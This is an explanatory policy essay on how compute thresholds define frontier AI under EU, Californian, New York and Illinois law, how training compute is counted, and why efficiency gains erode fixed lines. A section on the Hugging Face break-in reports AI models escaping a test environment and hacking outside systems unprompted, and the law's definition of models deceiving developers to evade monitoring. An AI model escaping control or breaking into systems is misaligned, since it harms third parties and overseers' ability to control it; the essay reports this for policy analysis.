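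The European Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the estimate to be accurate within 30%. A provider that honestly reports 9 × 10^24 operations may therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. SB 53 doesn't specify a method or a margin of error. Errors in the estimate matter much more for a run planned to finish just under the threshold than for a model at half or twice the threshold.

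### The thresholds in the laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10^26 threshold in October 2023. Companies developing models above it had to notify the federal government, report how they protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, no model on the market had crossed the 10^26 threshold at the time, and the figure has no strong technical basis. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 threshold.

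#### The European Union

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, and most must document the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

The Act describes the first tier without a compute figure, so the European Commission set one in its guidelines. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It chose that figure because companies typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters, a size the Act's recitals mention. Its eight examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations. *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, by the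 law firm Bird & Bird, notes that the draft guidelines had proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that some of its original examples, models that universities and non-profits had trained for research, were unrepresentative.

The 10^23 figure is only an indication. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the first tier even if its training took 10^24 operations. A model trained with fewer than 10^23 operations can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

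The Act itself sets the second-tier threshold at 10^25 and creates a rebuttable presumption that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because developers allocate chips in advance, this deadline can fall before training begins. To rebut the presumption, the provider must produce evidence that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept the argument that safeguards make a model harmless, because in its view the risk remains and needs managing. It can also designate models below the threshold as second-tier.

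A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model.

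A company like Airbnb that fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen is therefore unlikely to become a provider under the European rules. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of customer-service conversations takes about 4.2 × 10^20 operations, roughly one-eighth of even the lowest of these figures. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional cases.

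#### California

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training both took 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, which would make the cost condition the stricter of the two. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models with power to update its scope by regulation.

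SB 53 followed in 2025 and also started out broader than the law Newsom signed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the author narrowed it to meet opponents' concerns, in amendments printed only days before the committee's hearing on 11 September. The amendments excluded every foundation model below the compute threshold. They also raised the revenue figure for "large" developers from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

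The same amendments replaced the Attorney General's power to adjust the bill's scope with the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations, which the Legislature may ignore. Developers gain more certainty because no official can extend the law to them without a legislative vote, but an outdated threshold may stay in force. In the EU, the Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold.

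The final text, which AGORA reproduces, adds no cost condition to the 10^26 threshold. A "frontier developer" includes a person who has started to train such a model and "intends to use" that much compute, so the duty to report safety incidents can apply well before the run reaches the threshold.

The definition of a frontier developer also affects whether California's law would cover a company, such as Airbnb, that fine-tuned Qwen. The compute counted for the model includes the original training run. But the developer definition refers to compute that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb would have used only the small amount needed for fine-tuning. A court would probably count only that amount, though the developer definition also refers back to the model definition, which includes the original run, so there is some room for argument.

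#### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a test like SB 1047's, under which a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) calls the amendments a substantial overhaul that closely tracks SB 53. They dropped the cost condition and replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that the law applies from 1 January 2027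 to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state.

Illinois enacted the third state law, SB 315, in 2026. The Center for Data Innovation reports that its definition matches those in California's law and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives. Illinois imposes a heavier duty at the same compute threshold by requiring developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. CSIS notes that California and New York left this optional. The White House has asked Congress for a national framework that overrides state AI laws, so a federal definition could replace all three. Even without such a framework, California's yearly review must favor a federal definition if one exists.

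| Law | Threshold | Effect of exceeding it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological sequence models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, first tier | 10^23, for certain kinds of output (from the guidelines) | Indicates a general-purpose model | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, second tier | 10^25 | Rebuttable presumption of high-impact capabilities | As above |
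| EU rule for modifiers | One third of the original model's compute (from the guidelines) | The modifier becomes a provider | As above |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; strictest duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a risk framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26, with a revenue test for large developers | Similar to California | From January 2027 |
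| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Similar to California, plus outside evaluation | Enacted 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | 10^26 | Would set a federal definition | Discussion draft |

### What goes into the total

California's compute total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer later applies. A model below 10^26 at release can therefore cross the line through updates. The European Commission likewise treats a model and its developer's later versions as one model with one running total.

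For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission generally tells providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. For ordinary general-purpose models, they count only the compute that directly updates the parameters. A developer may therefore need to calculate two totals for the same model.

| Compute spent on | EU, towards 10^25 | California, towards 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Counts | Counts |
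| The developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded data | Counts | Not stated |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Does not count | Not stated |
| Training the "teacher" model in distillation | Does not count | Not stated; probably does not count |
| Training a model that scores answers | Does not count | Not stated |
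| Failed experiments | Do not count | Not stated |
| Safety testing | Does not count | Not stated |

#### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is training material that a model has generated. Suppose a developer has Llama 3.1 405B write ten trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains a model with 8 billion parameters on it. Generating a token takes one forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10^24 operations. Training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^22. The EU total includes both, including the compute for the nine trillion discarded tokens, because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. The small model's total is therefore about four-fifths of the 10^25 line, although its own training accounts for less than 1% of that total.

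The compute used to generate synthetic text would not count if the developer published the text. The Commission reasons that published synthetic text may be impossible to tell from other public text, so a developer who collects data from the web could not know what to include. The exclusion is sensible for text that other people generated, but a developer could also lower its own total by releasing the synthetic text it generated.

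The Commission excludes the compute used to train a distillation teacher, so the 3.8 × 10^25 operations that went into Llama itself stay out of the EU count. Developers often cannot find out the teacher's figure, and adding it would push even a tiny student of a large model over the threshold. But the exclusion also means that a compute definition can miss models that gained their capabilities through distillation. New York's original Act covered models distilled from frontier models, whatever their own compute, but the March amendments removed that provision.

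#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour behind its successful attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes versions that reward answers people prefer and others that reward answers a computer can verify, as in mathematics and programming. Producing the attempts, scoring them and updating the model all use compute.

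The updates clearly count in both jurisdictions. The European Commission's guidelines do not mention the attempts, but their general rule appears to include them, because the attempts resemble private synthetic data and contribute to the model's capabilities. Providers may leave out the compute for training a separate scoring model, but the guidelines do not mention the compute for running one. The developer in *Thomson* ran language models as judges on 32 extra chips throughout each reinforcement-learning stage and included those chips in its total.

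Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that laws should count only pre-training, the large initial run. They wrote that the research linking compute to ability measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, with 14% the largest share they knew of among big models. Developers also fine-tune a model many times, and recalculating the total for each version would be a burden. But they acknowledged that later improvements can raise ability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Their point about small shares has weakened as developers have devoted more compute to reinforcement learning, and the EU's one-third rule already spares most outside modifiers the paperwork. Counting the original developer's later training therefore seems the better rule, even though its effect on ability is less well understood.

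#### Failed runs and testing

The EU count excludes exploratory work that contributes to a model only through what people learn from it, such as an experiment that leads to a better training method. A large run that a developer abandons and restarts from scratch seems to fall under this exclusion. The treatment is less clear when engineers find an error halfway through a run, return to a saved copy and repeat two weeks of training. None of the discarded training remains in the final model, but a simple calculation from chip-hours would include it.

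The two counting methods can also give different totals for successful runs. Engineers often save memory by having chips repeat some calculations, and the Commission says providers need not count the repeats. The formula based on parameters and tokens leaves them out automatically, while the hardware formula includes them unless the provider subtracts them.

Leaving the compute used for safety tests out of the count is easier to justify, since counting it would give a developer close to the threshold a reason to test less. SB 53 does not mention testing, but its wording covers compute used to train or modify a model, and testing does neither.

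Developers in California will have to resolve the other gaps themselves, and outsiders will find it hard to check their answers. Heim and Koessler valued compute partly because cloud providers could confirm the totals. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to assess whether customers intended to train a covered model. CSIS points out that SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. A cloud provider may have records showing that a customer's training run passed 10^26 operations, but neither law requires it to disclose this.

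## How the compute lines have held up since 2023

The two main compute lines, 10^26 operations in the US and 10^25 in the EU, have not changed since late 2023. Training runs have meanwhile grown several-fold a year, so more models cross these lines. Developers have also learned to get more capability out of each operation, so strong models can stay below them. The same law can therefore come to cover many ordinary models while missing some of the best.

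When SB 53 passed, analysts gave opposite reasons for its yearly review. Orrick, in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), expected more models to cross 10^26 operations and explained the review as a guard against "scope creep". The same month, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained it as a response to efficiency gains, which could put more capable and riskier models under the line.

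### More models cross the lines

The most detailed forecast is in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which uses a database of notable models kept by the research group Epoch AI.

| Line | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |
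| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | Not given | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The forecast starts from the total computing that companies will use for AI, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from one analysis, and 6.3-fold, implied by past training data, with three times as much weight on the lower figure. They assume that 40% of the total goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divide this training compute among large and small models in the proportions that held from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run accounted for about 90% of training compute.

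The result depends on how concentrated the industry is. GPT-3 took 46% of the training compute in the 2020 data, while the largest model of 2022 took 15%. If many companies each train one big model, more models cross the line than if one company uses the same total compute on a single run. Kumar and Manning expect more companies to train at the largest scale, and that assumption raises their counts of models over the line. They also fitted the pattern to data that ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning took a large share of the compute at leading labs.

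The number of models a law covers will differ from these counts. Some of the models will come out only in China, and the EU's duties may not reach some image and video generators. The forecast also leaves out companies that modify someone else's model, though they may acquire duties of their own. The database includes only models that are widely cited, expensive, popular or otherwise notable, so it probably misses some smaller ones.

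Epoch AI projected that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would rise from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. It concluded that any law with a fixed line must either cope with many models or raise the line over time.

It is uncertain how many models had crossed 10^26 by late 2026, because outsiders have to infer most training totals from hardware, prices and speed. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts put only a few models above that line, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other big labs to follow soon. In December 2026 one leading lab disclosed that outside estimates of its models' training compute had usually been too high.

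### Strong models stay below them

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published on 4 December, is the best evidence of drift in the other direction. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Kaplan's fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Kaplan and McCandlish led the 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models, the line of research that first drew legislators to compute.

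SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report before releasing most of its 2026 models, although the company publishes safety reports on its models. Before the amendments of September 2025, the bill would have covered some models below the compute line.

Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may be exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training runs and replied in the same discussion, thinks they probably used more than 10^26 operations. If so, they make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a transparency report applies model by model. Anthropic would have to publish one for Fable but not for a model below that threshold that scored almost as well.

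Nesov's revisions show how little outsiders know about training compute. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations on hardware equivalent to 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but cut the hardware guess to about 25,000 after the disclosure.

Part of the difficulty is that the amount of work in an operation varies. Chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less precise 8-bit numbers. According to Nesov, Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit calculations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, while older chips did them about twice as fast. SB 53 does not specify a precision, so a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training on Rubin could more than quadruple the number of operations counted under the law with the same chips and training time.

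A low compute total also doesn't show that a model is safe. DeepSeek's models were below 10^26 operations in October 2025, yet the Carnegie Endowment noted that the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That weakness comes from how a developer trains a model to resist misuse, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

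### Why each operation goes further

Better algorithms explain much of the change. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated capability growth in recent years, though compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a rough outside estimate that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of progress, with larger training runs and better data accounting for the rest.

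Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind described the other causes in a 2025 essay. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Developers have since added other kinds of training that improve a model's abilities much more per operation.

Reinforcement learning is the most important of these. OpenAI's o1-high scored 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and 95% on hard mathematics problems, compared with 48% and 50% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess, which OpenAI has not confirmed, is that o1-high started from GPT-4o and used less than 10% more compute. If the guess is right, a regulator counting operations would have found the two models almost identical. DeepSeek reported a similar jump for R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics contest rose from 10% to 71% after reinforcement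 learning that used about a fifth as much compute as the original training run.

The gains also appear in Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. According to *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became prominent.

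Distillation also makes a model more capable without adding much to the training compute counted under the law. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took about 3% as much compute to train. Meta later distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one it called Behemoth.

Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. A reasoning model can answer a question better by working on it for longer, and products such as Anthropic's Claude Code give the model tools, files and databases to work with. Neither adds to training compute, so a model's legal status stays the same when somebody builds better software around it, even if it can then do things that nobody managed with it at release.

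Legislators could account for better pre-training algorithms by updating the compute threshold from time to time. Epoch AI and its co-authors doubt that this would be enough for the other changes, because nobody yet understands well how the different kinds of compute combine to produce a model's abilities. Two models with the same total compute can now differ greatly in ability, and changing the threshold would not separate them.

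### What a sixfold gain does to a fixed line

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put models and benchmarks from different years on a single scale to compare systems that were never evaluated on the same tests. They estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so developers need about a sixth of the compute to reach the same score a year later.

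A sixfold gain in efficiency each year compounds to 216-fold after three years. A result that took 10^26 operations at the start would then take about 5 × 10^23, only about five times the 10^23 that the European Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose.

The answer depends heavily on the rate, because small errors in it compound. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year.

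| Yearly gain | Compute needed after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After three years, the gains at the two rates differ almost tenfold, but at either rate, work that once needed 10^26 operations falls below the EU's line too within about two and a quarter years. CNAS, a Washington think tank, had earlier forecast that cheaper chips and better algorithms together would cut the cost of training a model of any given ability about 1,000-fold in five years, or about fourfold a year. A sixfold yearly gain from algorithms alone would achieve the same reduction in under four years.

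The sixfold figure is uncertain because it depends on estimates of how much compute past models used, and Kaplan says outsiders have overestimated this for Claude. If the same is true of other recent models, the real gain has been faster. Small developers may not get all of that gain, since techniques such as distillation need a strong model to learn from, and a method that works in a huge run may do less in a small one. Equal benchmark scores also don't mean equal danger, since a small model might match an older large one on science questions and still be worse at running a cyberattack over several days.

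The calculation also describes labs that are catching up better than it describes the leading ones. The leading labs use the same algorithms with more compute, so the best model of 2026 is far ahead of any model that 5 × 10^23 operations could produce. The calculation still shows that a fixed compute line cannot represent the same level of ability for more than a year or two.

### The Hugging Face break-in

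The first serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026. Two AI models escaped an internal OpenAI test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to evaluate their cyber skills, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

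OpenAI disclosed the incident voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's SB 53 did not require a report because, according to the state, the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

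"Reporting threshold" could mean the compute line or the level of harm, but the statute's own definition of a "critical safety incident" is enough to explain the result. The law, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
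- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage does not meet the first three. The fourth comes closest, because the models did get around OpenAI's controls. But the state would also have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the risk of a catastrophe materially increased. OpenAI could also have argued that the models were under evaluation, although a test of cyber skills is not obviously designed to provoke deception.

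The harm definition alone excluded the incident, so raising or lowering the compute line would not have produced a report. The line was at most a second obstacle. Reportable incidents must involve a frontier model, so a break-in by models below 10^26 operations would fall outside the law however much damage they did. OpenAI probably had models above the line by late 2025, and new models in internal testing are likely to be among its largest, but Kaplan's disclosure makes the inference that the models involved were above the line weaker than it looked in July.

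California's response fits this reading. In September, Governor Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), whose preamble cites AI agents that had worked to defeat security protocols. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report's main recommendations include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout development, and state power to order an emergency shutdown, but not a new compute figure. The announcement also calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow". If legislators took "all" literally, the 10^26 line would no longer decide who has to meet them.

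OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for similar changes in August. It wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to treat as serious any conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information. Under those changes, the Hugging Face break-in would have counted without requiring an injury, and the compute line could have stayed where it was.

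State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blames Newsom's veto of its broader predecessor, SB 1047. That bill would have been more likely to cover this incident because it required developers to report incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. It would still have applied only to models above its compute and cost thresholds.

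The gap matters because SB 53 is largely a law for gathering evidence. Its findings call timely reporting essential for informing officials of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Singer and colleagues describe the law as an attempt to learn about AI risks before legislators commit to heavier rules, and say California must still ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

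### A federal line at 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would set its compute line at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level in the state laws. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a line this low will cover start-ups.

The objection has some merit. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in chip rental in 2024, which a well-funded young company could afford. In the analysis behind Kumar and Manning's lower growth rate, chips become about 1.65 times as efficient each year. If rental prices fell at the same rate, the same run would cost about $1 million by 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by then is also hard to reconcile with a law meant for a few very large companies.

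Supporters of the lower line can reply that the start-ups that have trained at this scale so far were unusual. Kumar and Manning name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as the relative newcomers near the frontier, and all three had raised very large sums. A typical start-up builds on someone else's model, and a law can keep such companies outside its scope by counting only the compute they add, as the EU's one-third rule largely does. The EU has also applied duties above 10^25 since August 2025, so a start-up that trains at this scale and sells in Europe already has to take that line into account.

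Anthropic's own disclosure provides a stronger argument for the lower figure. A federal law with a 10^26 threshold would exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best available when they came out and that a law on frontier AI should cover.

But lowering the line would help only briefly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, then about 15 months after a tenfold cut, developers could reach the same ability below the new line too. By then more small companies would be above it. Deciding how heavy the duties should be and giving small firms some protection would therefore settle the dispute with Sacks better than choosing between 10^25 and 10^26. At 10^25, a duty to notify the government would cost a start-up little, while compulsory outside audits could cost it a great deal.

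### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds say much of this criticism misses the thresholds' purpose. Heim and Koessler proposed them only as a first filter before testing, and expected regulators to update the figures and add other measures as the technology changed. Epoch AI and its co-authors criticize thresholds but agree that a threshold can be useful for choosing which models to examine, even if it predicts ability badly. They also expected the most capable models to keep appearing among those that used the most compute.

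That last expectation is now in doubt. If Nesov is right that Anthropic's strongest models are above 10^26 operations, the line still catches the leading models and misses only those just behind them. But Nesov also guesses that new methods have made training about three times as efficient since Anthropic trained the first version of Fable, so matching that model would now take about 10^26 operations. If so, after another year of similar progress, a model as capable as today's leaders could be trained with far fewer operations than the line, which would then fail as a filter.

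The first-filter defence also assumes a second stage of assessment. Under the EU law, providers can rebut the presumption at 10^25 and the Commission can designate models below it, so there is a remedy, at least on paper, for models the threshold wrongly includes or misses. The defence therefore works well for the EU's threshold, but poorly for the one in California's SB 53, which has neither mechanism and uses the threshold as the whole test.

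The compute threshold is hard to update because legislators have wanted it to serve two aims that require opposite changes. Covering any model with a dangerous level of ability means lowering the threshold as algorithms improve, by a factor of six each year at Ho and colleagues' rate, until it reaches models that many universities and small firms could train. Covering the most advanced models of the day means raising it as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning's relative threshold, which covers models within a factor of ten of the largest run, would keep the number of covered models steady at about 15 a year. But it would have risen above the compute used by many of the efficient models that Kaplan described, leaving them uncovered. A developer also could not be sure whether its model was covered without knowing the size of a rival's largest run, which companies seldom publish.

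The same weakness affects proposals for international agreements to monitor large clusters of chips. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN saw Anthropic's figures as bad news for these proposals, because a dangerous model might not need a cluster big enough to be noticed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, which nobody has established.

California's first yearly review of SB 53's definitions is due four weeks after Kaplan's disclosure. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would probably cover many of the models the law now misses, but only until the threshold went out of date again. A power to designate individual models below the threshold, like the Commission's, would last longer but give up some of the certainty that made compute attractive to legislators.

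## Defining by measured capability, and combining tests

A regulator that wants to cover a model below the compute threshold needs another criterion, and the obvious one is what the model can do. A capability-based definition covers a system if it reaches a specified level of ability in tests, for example at finding software flaws.

Measured capability is distinct from both how users perceive a system and how its developer built it. A chatbot that every user recognises as software may still be able to hack into a bank. People mark some capability tests, but they judge the work, regardless of whether they think a person did it. Two developers can reach the same score with very different amounts of compute, and a finished model's score can rise when somebody gives it better tools or more time.

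### The EU's "high-impact capabilities"

Under Article 3(64) of the AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it matches or exceeds the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 provides two routes from there into the upper tier of models with systemic risk. A model belongs in that tier if suitable technical methods, including benchmarks, show that it has high-impact capabilities. The presumption at 10^25 operations spares the Commission from running those tests on every large model. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, and Annex XIII lists what it must take into account:

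- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the data set;
- the training compute, or stand-ins such as the cost, length or energy use of the training run;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access;
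- the number of registered end users.

Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations concerns measured capability. The rest describe the model's design or its audience, so the Commission could in principle designate a mediocre model with very many users.

The Commission can start a designation itself or act on an alert from a panel of independent scientists. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons. A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

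No designation or successful rebuttal seems to have become public by early December 2026. One plausible reason is that the leading models probably all exceed 10^25 operations, which leaves the Commission few to designate. Another is that a provider that rebuts the presumption has to tell its customers and investors that its model is not among the best. The Commission has moved faster where it needs only a user count. On 31 August it designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

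#### A bar that moves with the leaders

The European test is relative, so its threshold rises as the best models improve. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored about 154 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. A year later the record was 174. The provider of a model that scored 154 would have had little hope of a rebuttal in late 2025 but might have a good case now, even though the model's capabilities have not changed. Scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of about 152 to 158 for Gemini 3 Pro, so it can be unclear even whether one model "matches" another.

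A definition based on absolute ability avoids this. President Biden's 2023 executive order, now revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its performance at dangerous tasks, such as "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to make chemical or biological weapons. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues reproduce the text in a set of annotated legal definitions. The order's 10^26 threshold was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. But a definition based on absolute ability covers more models over time, as better methods let smaller developers reach the same ability.

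Other parts of the European text also limit the role of capability scores. Systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", and Lenhart and colleagues note that this makes it unclear whether discrimination and manipulative design count, since much older systems cause them too. The definition of a general-purpose model also requires that it perform its tasks "competently", but the Commission has not explained how well it must perform to meet that condition. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, so a company could argue that a model it runs only internally is outside the law, however well it scores. This argument may soon matter, because Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that incidents inside the labs have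 become the first enforcement test of these rules.

### What a test score can establish

Benchmarks become less useful for telling models apart as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI has traced the history of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test was new, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. A statute with a threshold of 85% would have singled out GPT-4 in 2023, but by 2025 it would have treated GPT-4 and much better models alike.

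When a model gets the top score on a test, the result shows only that it is at least that capable. This is enough to bring the model into a law's scope, but it cannot justify leaving the model out. Developers have the same difficulty when they defend their releases. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that they do so partly by arguing that a model's risk is below some upper limit. A provider trying to rebut the European presumption would need tests hard enough to show that its model is less capable than the leading models.

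METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with no maximum score. It estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The scale still depends on having enough long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law set its threshold at ten hours, nobody could say with confidence whether that model was above or below it. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, reports that METR later put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks.

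METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Models did less well where the work needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI notes in *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* that the recent acceleration in scores is also concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A legal threshold based on such scores may reflect a model's hacking ability reasonably well but its other abilities poorly.

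#### The budget changes the score

Testers have to limit how much work a model may do on each task, usually by capping the number of tokens it can use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on its cyber tasks with different token limits and estimated the length of task they complete 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* puts this at roughly 2 hours for the leading models with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. A law with a threshold of eight hours would therefore cover the same models or not depending on the token limit the tester chose.

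About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million tokens. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, until testers allowed at least 30 million. Newer models gained more from larger token budgets than older ones did, so the trend in ability over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A fixed budget would therefore most understate the abilities of the newest models, which are the ones legislators care about.

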